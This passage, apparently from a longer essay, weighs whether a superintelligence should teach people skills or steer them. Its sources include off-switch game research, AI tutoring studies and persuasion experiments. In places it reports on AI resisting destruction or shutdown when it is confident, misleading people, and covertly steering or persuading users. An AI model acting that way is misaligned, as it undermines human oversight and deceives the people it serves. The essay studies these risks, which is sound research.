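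Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a different approach. They propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without forming any view about which goals they have. In the simplest version of their measure, you take a person's chance of achieving each goal, square it, add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of four goals would have 2 bits of power. (The full measure also discounts goals that take longer to reach.)

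This measure would often favour boosts. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of achieving whichever of four goals they choose. The squares of the four chances add up to 1, so they have 0 bits. A nudge that raised the chance for one goal to 90 percent but lowered it to 30 percent for the others would leave them with about 0.1 bits. A boost that raised the chance to 70 percent for all four would give them about 1 bit. An AI with this objective wouldn't favour any of the four goals, so the kind of conflict behind Proposition 3 would largely disappear.

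Heitzig and Potham also suggest a way to give their AI a reason to care about how well people decide. If its model of human behaviour allowed for people choosing more rationally in some situations than in others, the AI would tend to seek out the situations where they choose more rationally. They expect the AI to teach people useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

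The AI might not teach people, because the measure counts what they can achieve with its help. A person with an obedient and capable servant could score as highly as a person with a good education. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help.

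The other possible reason to boost people is as insurance, in case the superintelligence is wrong about what is best for them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an AI that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person decide whether to stop it. They prove that an uncertain AI does best by letting the person decide, if the person always judges correctly. If the person makes mistakes, the answer depends on how uncertain the AI is and how bad the mistakes are. For example, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

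Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the person's judgement as fixed, but a boost could improve it. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of benefiting someone by 10 and a 40 percent chance of harming them by 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the person can tell good plans from bad ones 55 percent of the time, letting them decide is worth only 1.5, and the AI should go ahead without asking. If a boost raises their accuracy to 70 percent, letting them decide is worth 3. Both parties gain from the boost because the person can catch some of the AI's mistakes.

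A superintelligence would often be much surer than this. In the example, letting the person decide gives better results on average only if the person is right more often than the AI expects to be. An AI that was 99 percent sure of its plan would need a person who was right more than 99 percent of the time, and no realistic boost could achieve that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a newer version of the game and similarly concludes that if people are imperfect decision makers, an AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

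A superintelligence could still have good reason to be unsure what people want, which is one of the situations in which Hertwig recommends boosting. It might know almost everything about pensions but not whether someone would rather retire early or give more to their children.

A superintelligence could also be wrong about how the world will change. Koralus argues that every nudge depends on its designer's picture of how the world works, and that people who always rely on it have fewer chances to discover that the picture is out of date. In much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, and it made sense not to think much about it. When those pensions became less common, the same habit served them badly. Today's default plans often invest in index funds, which hold shares in listed companies. If privately owned AI companies came to dominate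 the economy, those funds could miss much of its growth. Koralus doesn't predict this, but if it happened, people who understood their investments would be more likely to notice and respond.

But an AI that is confidently wrong won't see any need for insurance. A well-meaning superintelligence with a bias it couldn't detect would be in this position, although its mistakes are the ones people would most need to catch. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume there is always some chance it will break down or become corrupted, however confident it is. It would then have a reason not to let people depend on it too much, since they might have to manage without it or protect themselves against it.

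This insurance only works if people's errors differ from the AI's. A superintelligence might teach everyone to interpret test results while believing that a disease is ten times as common as it is. People might then do the arithmetic perfectly, but if they got the base rate from the superintelligence, they would all repeat its mistake.

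## Can AI teach people to decide better, or does it make them dependent?

To boost people, a superintelligence would need something worth teaching and a way of teaching it that left them able to manage alone. Human researchers devised the frequency tree, the two-drawer rule and most of the other boosts that have done well in trials. Some researchers have since used computers for part of this work, both to find good ways to decide and to help teach them. Early experiments suggest that people can learn from such systems. In other experiments, though, people who had help from an AI learned less than people who had no help.

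### Finding a rule and teaching it

Researchers call this approach AI-powered boosting. One difficulty is that a teacher can't see mistakes in planning, because planning happens in people's heads. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, addressed this with a game that makes planning visible. Players guide a spider through a web in three moves, each of which wins or loses money. The amounts start out hidden, and clicking to reveal one costs $1. Each click represents a step of planning, and the $1 represents the effort it takes.

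The first move is worth −$4, −$2, $2 or $4, and the second −$8, −$4, $4 or $8. The third is worth −$48, −$24, $24 or $48, so it matters far more. The researchers wanted the game to resemble decisions such as whether to start writing a paper or watch a video, where the long-term result matters more than how the first few minutes feel.

AI-powered boosting then works like this:

1. Researchers describe the decision mathematically, including the possible amounts, the moves and the cost of each click.
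2. A computer searches for the strategy with the highest expected winnings after subtracting the cost of the clicks.
3. Software turns that strategy into feedback or written instructions.
4. People either practise with the feedback until they can use the strategy alone, or follow the instructions while they decide.

In the spider game, the computer found that players should start by revealing the amounts at the end of the web. If they find a $48, they should go there at once without checking the steps in between, because even the worst path to $48 is worth 48 − 8 − 4 = $36, which is as much as the best path to $24 (24 + 8 + 4). Another path ending in $48 might be worth a little more, but on average looking for it costs more than the player would gain.

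The tutor comments on how people plan, and not only on where they move. Suppose a player has the information b and makes click c. Let Q(b, c) be the expected result of that click if the player does everything right afterwards. The cost of choosing it is then

loss = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

where c′ stands for any of the things the player could have done instead. After a poor click, the tutor highlights the better ones and makes the player wait, with a longer wait for a bigger loss.

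In each experiment, some people practised with this tutor, some with feedback only on their moves, and some with no feedback. Everyone then took a test without help. A score of 0 matches choosing at random, and 100 matches the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Harder game with five moves | 75 | 57 | 58 |
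| Harder game, one day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Game with no obvious pattern | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The tutor did significantly better than practice alone in every row. The harder games are good evidence that people had learned a skill, because the researchers took away the help and changed the problem as well. (Different people took part in each experiment, so the higher score after a day doesn't mean that the skill grew overnight.)

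The results from the road trip are less encouraging. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, where hotel prices varied most, so it again made sense to start planning at the end. But the tutor's advantage over practice alone shrank from 0.59 standard deviations in the original game to 0.18, and its advantage over feedback on moves could easily be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues think people would transfer even less of the skill to real life, where nothing would suggest that planning a trip was related to a spider game.

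People also seem to have learned a rule without fully learning when to use it. In a follow-up experiment, they kept using it in a game where it no longer helped much. Savers who have memorised the 1/N rule have a similar problem when the list of funds changes. Callaway and colleagues say that researchers should solve this before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) gave people instructions to follow as they decided, instead of training them. Their software starts from the best strategy, finds a logical formula that approximates it, puts the formula's parts in order and translates them into English with a dictionary the researchers wrote. For the road trip, the instructions amount to checking the airport hotels until you find the cheapest possible price or have checked them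 all.

Becker and colleagues first compared step-by-step instructions they had written themselves with a flowchart of the same strategy. Among 42 people, those given the instructions followed the strategy in 85 percent of their clicks and took 21 seconds per problem, compared with 69 percent and 32 seconds for those given the flowchart. In a second experiment with 109 people, instructions generated by the software improved choices about a road trip and a mortgage.

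These instructions are a short-term boost, like the leaflet that gives the figure "9 of 98". Becker and colleagues chose this approach partly because training on simple tasks rarely carries over to complex ones. But an AI that can supply the right instructions for every decision gives people little reason to learn them.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A bright teenager could probably have worked out the best strategy for the spider game. Chess is a better test of whether people can learn strategies that only a machine has found, because computers have played it far better than any human for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings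 for ideas that human players don't have, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position scores higher in that direction when the idea is present. To find such directions, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

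v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point along the lines, where z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ the list for a rejected one. Keeping the total small makes most entries of v zero, so that it picks out one idea instead of a mixture. (If the idea is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality points the other way.)

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions on which a late version of AlphaZero and a clearly stronger one disagreed. They kept an idea only if an early version, which chose the final version's move less than a fifth of the time, could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because those ideas did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

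Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 after. All four improved, though by very different amounts. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, and another from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

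This is evidence that the best human players can learn from a superhuman program, but weak evidence about how much. There was no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think that players this good already do.

Even if the whole improvement is real, it is weak evidence of how much superhuman knowledge people can absorb in general. The researchers chose ideas that another program could learn quickly and taught them to some of the best chess players in the world. After the lesson, these players still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from the number of positions it examines, which people can't learn to match.

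A player can find a move without trusting it enough to play it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one. The researchers suspect that the grandmasters fell back on more familiar strategies.

### What a simple rule leaves out

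The grandmasters studied examples, not written rules, because Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe the ideas without oversimplifying them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, tempting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

Strong players would learn almost nothing from the summary "provoke a weakness first", because they already know it. The new part was that the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which let White give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. If Black hadn't advanced the pawn, the same sacrifice would have lost the game, so a player who only learned "sacrifice the queen" would usually lose.

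The spider game provides a milder example. When the researchers removed its obvious pattern, the best strategy became complicated. People who had trained with the tutor used something close to it only about 17 percent of the time, though people who had practised alone hardly ever did. The tutor's group instead looked for a path that started well, then skipped ahead to check how it ended. This strategy ignored much of what the computer would have checked, but they still scored well above people who had practised alone.

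How much accuracy a simplification loses therefore depends on the decision. Becker and colleagues call their instructions "lossy simplifications" and acknowledge that, for some problems, there may be no description in words that comes close to the best strategy. A simple rule can match a complex model in noisy problems with little data, as the bank-failure tree did, but in chess a single detail can reverse the right answer. A superintelligence would probably be most useful in problems like chess, where it would also have the most trouble teaching what it knows.

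### When help gets in the way of learning

The grandmasters had to look for a move themselves before they saw AlphaZero's answer. Many people use AI to avoid that kind of effort. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this affects learning. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

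The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, but it is about 15 percent of the total. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those who had it. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

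Recordings of people's screens show that they used the assistant in very different ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
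| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who were more curious or able may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

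Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about design because they varied the AI itself in a field experiment with high-school mathematics students. As *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* summarises the experiment, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved students' work during practice but made them perform worse when they later worked alone. A version with safeguards designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

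AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who had hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those without help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

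Experts can also lose skills they already have. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects examples from several professions. In one study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks without it. In another, auditors who had worked mainly with support software were less able to do audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Doctors who relied on decision support became less confident in their own diagnoses.

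This evidence is weaker than the experiments on learning. The findings about financial professionals rely on their own reports, and much of the research concerns older software. The auditors' firms may also have differed in other ways. People can lose confidence without losing skill, but a doctor who no longer trusts her own judgement is less likely to overrule the software when it is wrong.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this kind of deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a beginner never acquires the skill. It describes Shen and Tamkin's participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and were beginners only with this library. Experience in a field may therefore offer little protection against never-skilling when people learn something new within it.

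To tell whether an AI has made people dependent, we need to take it away and compare them with people who never had it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students wrote worse comments on one another's work after losing an AI assistant. That may only mean the assistant had been useful, just as most people do sums more slowly without a calculator. Shen and Tamkin's study and the school experiment are more worrying because people who had used AI did worse than those who hadn't.

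### What separated learning from dependence

People learned most when they had to do some of the thinking themselves, before or after the AI answered. The grandmasters tried each puzzle first, and the spider players chose each click before the tutor responded. Both groups also knew they would soon have to manage without the AI. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, as an employer might.

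Other education studies reach similar conclusions. *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*, a systematic review, finds that AI helped students plan and check their learning most clearly when teachers had trained them to use it or given them prompts designed for the task. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that an AI mentor can help disadvantaged students manage their learning if it is allowed to discuss strategies but not to give answers.

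Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics*, propose that AI in everyday software should prompt people to think. For example, it might ask what a writer wants to say, or show how other people have approached the same topic, instead of rewriting the paragraph. The researchers want AI to increase the effort that builds understanding, but not the effort of dealing with a confusing screen.

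However, effort alone isn't enough. In one experiment, Callaway and colleagues separated the two parts of the tutor's feedback. People who only had to wait after a mistake averaged 78, and people who only saw what they should have done averaged 72. Neither average differed reliably from the 76 of people who had no feedback. Only the combination helped, raising the average to 88. The wait probably made people notice the correction, but it also worked as a small punishment, so this boost didn't rely entirely on people seeing the reasons for the rule.

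These features all make the AI less convenient, so people who have a choice may avoid them. Someone with a deadline will probably prefer an assistant that writes the code to one that asks questions about it. A firm that sells both then has reason to promote the first, even if its customers would say they want to learn.

### Is an explanation a nudge or a boost?

Franklin (2022) argues in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI explains its answer, whether people learn from the explanation depends on what kind of explanation it is.

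Suppose a bank's AI turns down a loan. A local explanation gives the main reason, such as the applicant's debts. A concept-based explanation refers to a familiar idea, such as financial stability. Franklin regards both as close to nudges, because they supply a little relevant information at the moment someone decides whether to accept the AI's advice. A global explanation describes how much each factor counts across all applications. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as having $2,000 less debt. Franklin places these closer to boosts, because they can teach people which factors matter and when the AI is likely to be wrong.

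This is a reasonable first guess, but Franklin offers no data, and the chess study suggests that the kind of explanation may matter less than what people do with it. AlphaZero's solutions were local, since each explained a single position, yet the grandmasters solved more of the new puzzles after studying them. A loan officer could read a counterfactual explanation, which is also local, without learning anything from it.

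Learning how an AI behaves is also different from learning about the world. A loan officer who studied many counterfactual explanations might become good at predicting the AI's decisions without getting better at telling who will repay. This skill would help the officer notice odd decisions, but it wouldn't help much if the AI were unavailable.

Franklin suggests an experiment to test whether an AI's explanations improve doctors' own skill. Some doctors would look for pneumonia in X-rays without AI, some with AI alone, and some with AI and either a local or a global explanation. Two weeks later, all of them would repeat the task without AI. Franklin says that doctors who did as well as before would appear to have gained capability. But they might also do as well because the AI had never helped them. It would be better to compare them with the doctors who had worked without AI both times.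 If the doctors who had seen explanations did better, the explanations had probably worked as a boost.

### When competence costs good outcomes

Even an excellent tutor can't always bring people close to the AI's level. Suppose an AI chooses the right treatment for 990 of every 1,000 patients, and the best rule a doctor can learn is right for 800. If a hospital required doctors to rely on their own competence, 190 more of every 1,000 patients would get the wrong treatment. Few patients would accept that to preserve their doctor's autonomy, or even their own.

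Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing a skill can be harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if they produce better code with AI, and most people don't miss the mental arithmetic they lost to the calculator. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values.

People can keep a skill without using it for every decision. Doctors could practise on old cases and still use the AI for real patients, so that they could manage if it failed. This would avoid most of the 190 errors, but the practice would take time, and people may not keep it up if the AI never seems to fail. Such practice would be most worthwhile where an AI failure would do serious harm and people could realistically do the job themselves.

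Another reply is that knowing when to defer is itself a skill, so someone who leaves most decisions to an AI could still be competent if they could tell which ones to leave to it. Some evidence suggests that people can learn part of this skill. According to the review of AI and metacognition, a chatbot that gave students feedback on their thinking made them better at telling their correct judgements from their incorrect ones.

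But to know when to defer, people also have to recognise when the AI is wrong. Buijsman and colleagues argue that current systems give them few signs of this. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable. An image-recognition system that mistakes another bright yellow object for a banana may give no sign of the error, and may even report high confidence. The follow-up to the spider game is also discouraging, since people had trouble telling where even one simple rule applied.

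The task also becomes harder as the AI improves. Imagine a person who notices 60 percent of the AI's mistakes but also doubts 5 percent of its right answers. Whenever they have doubts, they decide for themselves and are right 80 percent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | AI right 900 times | AI right 990 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the person notices | 60 | 6 |
| Right answers the person doubts | 45 | about 50 |
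| Mistakes corrected | 48 | about 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 9 | about 10 |
| Right decisions in the end | 939 | about 985 |

The person's judgement adds 39 right decisions with the weaker AI but loses about 5 with the stronger one, although the person is equally skilled in both cases. As with the medical test, this is because of the base rate. When the AI is almost always right, most doubts about it are false alarms. To improve on the stronger AI's decisions, this person would have to doubt fewer than about 1 in 40 of its right answers. With a superintelligence the limit could be far stricter, and in many fields people would do best never to overrule it, if it was trying to help them.

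People could instead choose what to delegate based on the kind of question. A patient might let the AI estimate a drug's chance of working and its possible side effects, then decide for herself whether the benefit is worth the nausea. Becker and colleagues likewise argue for helping people make decisions that depend on personal values, instead of delegating them. The AI's advantage would probably be smaller for these decisions, and a skill such as interpreting risks would help the patient apply her own priorities to the facts.

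This seems the most promising version of the reply, because it doesn't require people to catch a superintelligence's mistakes one by one. But they would still have to separate facts from values, which is often difficult. For example, an AI that lists three side effects out of twenty has judged which ones matter. If the same AI taught people when to defer, it would influence how often they deferred to it. People who could no longer do the work themselves would have little basis for questioning its advice.

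## Can better skills protect people from a far more capable persuader?

People who rely on an AI may have little basis for questioning it, but advocates of boosting think skills can protect people from influence as well as help them decide. Herzog and Hertwig call capable citizens a "first line of response" to threats such as manipulative digital choice architectures, since laws and other systemic remedies take longer. Firms now design most of those architectures, and their staff aren't vastly cleverer than their users. A superintelligence would be vastly cleverer than the people it influenced, and it could argue with each of them individually.

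### Checking sources and recognising tricks

One defensive boost is lateral reading, which professional fact-checkers practise. A reader who finds an unfamiliar website praising a diet pill searches for what others say about the organisation behind it instead of studying the site's arguments, and may discover that the organisation sells the pill. This suits the weaker party in an argument, because the reader doesn't have to know more than the writer. But it only works if the reader can find sources that the writer doesn't control.

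Another defensive boost is inoculation, or practice at spotting manipulation. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that weakened versions of an argument could prepare people to resist the full-strength version, much as a vaccine does. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options). In the game Bad News, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. After playing, they rated tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable.

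Those lower ratings could mean that players had become more discerning, or only more suspicious. Suppose someone believes 70 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones. If training lowers those numbers to 50 and 20, the person is more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If it lowers only the second number, to 20, the person has become more discerning.

The evidence that better skills protect people is fairly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a briefing. But in five other studies with 7,286 participants, learning about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, and helped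 them tell true from false only if they also saw a prompt to think about accuracy. This makes sense because a true message, such as a flood warning, can be as frightening as a false one.

Most of these studies used posts, headlines and other fixed material. *AI Watchdog* points out that inoculation may not carry over to conversations with an AI, where helpful and manipulative replies can be mixed. Inoculation would also help little against an AI that persuaded people without the usual tricks.

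### How AI out-argued champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

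| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved afterwards, but by so little that it could have been chance.

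In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come mainly from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of opinion change than the number of accurate claims.

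This weakens the case for defensive boosts. Inoculation teaches people to notice scapegoating and emotional language, but this AI mostly made factual claims, some of them wrong. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would have taken over an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Knowing more about the issue seems to have helped a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

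But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when it was measured again after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas most people can ignore a stranger who wants to discuss zoning or taxes.

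### Hidden steering and open argument

In everyday use, a chatbot has fewer chances to make a sustained case. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was unmodified, and the other secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Some people with the unmodified chatbot also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

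Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that striking experimental results haven't translated into real-world persuasion.

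The experiment doesn't show that open persuasion works better than hidden persuasion. The hidden chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, and people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so its group probably heard much less argument. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. A superintelligence that handled people's news, work and shopping would have many more chances to persuade them, and could create others.

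Hidden steering can strongly affect people's choices as well as their political opinions. In one shopping experiment, an AI assistant covertly promoted a random fifth of the books in an online catalogue. Shoppers picked a promoted book 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the books were promoted through ordinary search placement. Most shoppers didn't notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference.

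Still, the 21-point shift counts against the hope that making influence visible will keep it small. Open argument differs from a classic nudge because it gives people reasons and leaves the choice architecture alone, and from a boost because it changes people's opinions without teaching them a new skill. Yet it has the features that were supposed to make boosts respectful of autonomy, since people can see it, reason about it and walk away from it. Influence with all these features can still give whoever controls it a great deal of power over what people choose.

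### Do warnings make people harder to persuade?

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it and had instructions to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably didn't reduce persuasion because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

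A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a short notice before a political conversation with an AI. It explained that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that someone may have prompted the model to persuade. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

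In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. The AI was about as persuasive when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. It became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it not to use facts or reasoned argument. The experiment was designed to detect a halving of the AI's effect, so it could have missed a smaller reduction from the warning.

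Together, these results might mean that warnings make people more discerning. An AI's attempt to persuade you is a good reason to suspect that you have heard only one side of a disputed policy, but it is no reason to reject strong evidence that a conspiracy theory is false. However, the studies used different warnings, models and topics, and the political warnings may simply have led people to discount whatever the AI told them. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is reassuring, but they didn't test whether people remained open to accurate information.

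The warnings were also closer to educative nudges than to long-term boosts, because people read them just before the conversation. To find out whether a lasting skill helps, researchers could randomly assign people to training, a warning or neither. Some weeks later, without a reminder, everyone would talk to an AI that argued for a true claim or a false one. The training would have worked if it made people better at resisting the false claims without making them less willing to accept the true ones. Repeating the test with a more persuasive AI would show whether the training still worked.

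Arguing back is one skill worth testing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more open to its view, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. People could learn that arguing back helps them test their own view, even if the AI will never change its position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing, but couldn't show that this was what protected them. They also cite an earlier study in which AI was about equally persuasive whether people took it for a human or a machine, so Tomaino's finding may not hold for every topic.

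### When the persuader is far more capable

If a future AI were three times as persuasive as the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and a warning still halved its effect, people who had read the warning would move by about 19 points, which is more than people without a warning moved in the experiment.

People could instead judge an AI by its record, which doesn't require them to win an argument with it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with helpful and unhelpful assistants. When people got feedback on the assistant's accuracy, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time in conversation and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, at least as often as the helpful one.

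People can learn whom to trust only on questions whose answers they later find out. A superintelligence could be right for years about the weather, car repairs and medical tests, and people would be sensible to trust it more. If it then misled them about something they couldn't check, such as the effects of a new law over 30 years, their skill at tracking its record would make them easier to persuade.

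Restricting the AI has worked better so far than training people. Limiting the AI to human speed removed its lead over the debaters, which coaching had failed to do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, and that people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had argued against the theory. When the researchers instructed the model to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. But users can't impose such limits on a chatbot that someone else runs, and perhaps nobody could impose them on a superintelligence.

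Skills would probably help most by letting people control when and how they interact with the persuader. Someone could make it a rule never to make a major decision during a conversation with an AI, or to ask an independent source first. In the conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, so a second source can help even people who were fooled at the time. Waiting may also help, since the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study faded, although nobody measured how much they fade in a day or a week.

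Like lateral reading, these habits don't require people to be cleverer than the persuader, but they have the same weakness. If a superintelligence wrote most of the news, ran the search engines and advised everyone's friends, a person who looked outside the conversation for a second opinion would often get the superintelligence's opinion again.

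## Does building competence only move the design choice up a level?

People have to learn the habit of seeking a second opinion from someone. If they learned it from a superintelligence, it would have decided when they should use the habit and which sources they should treat as independent. Every boost involves decisions like these. Critics can therefore object that boosting leaves the designer's influence in place, and only moves it from the setting in which people choose to the skills they choose with. The argument runs as follows:

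1. Anyone who teaches people to decide needs a curriculum, and so must settle which skills to teach, with which examples, in what order, to whom, and by what standard of success.
2. Different curricula lead people to different choices.
3. A superintelligence can foresee which choices each curriculum would lead to.
4. So when a superintelligence selects a curriculum, it selects people's choices.

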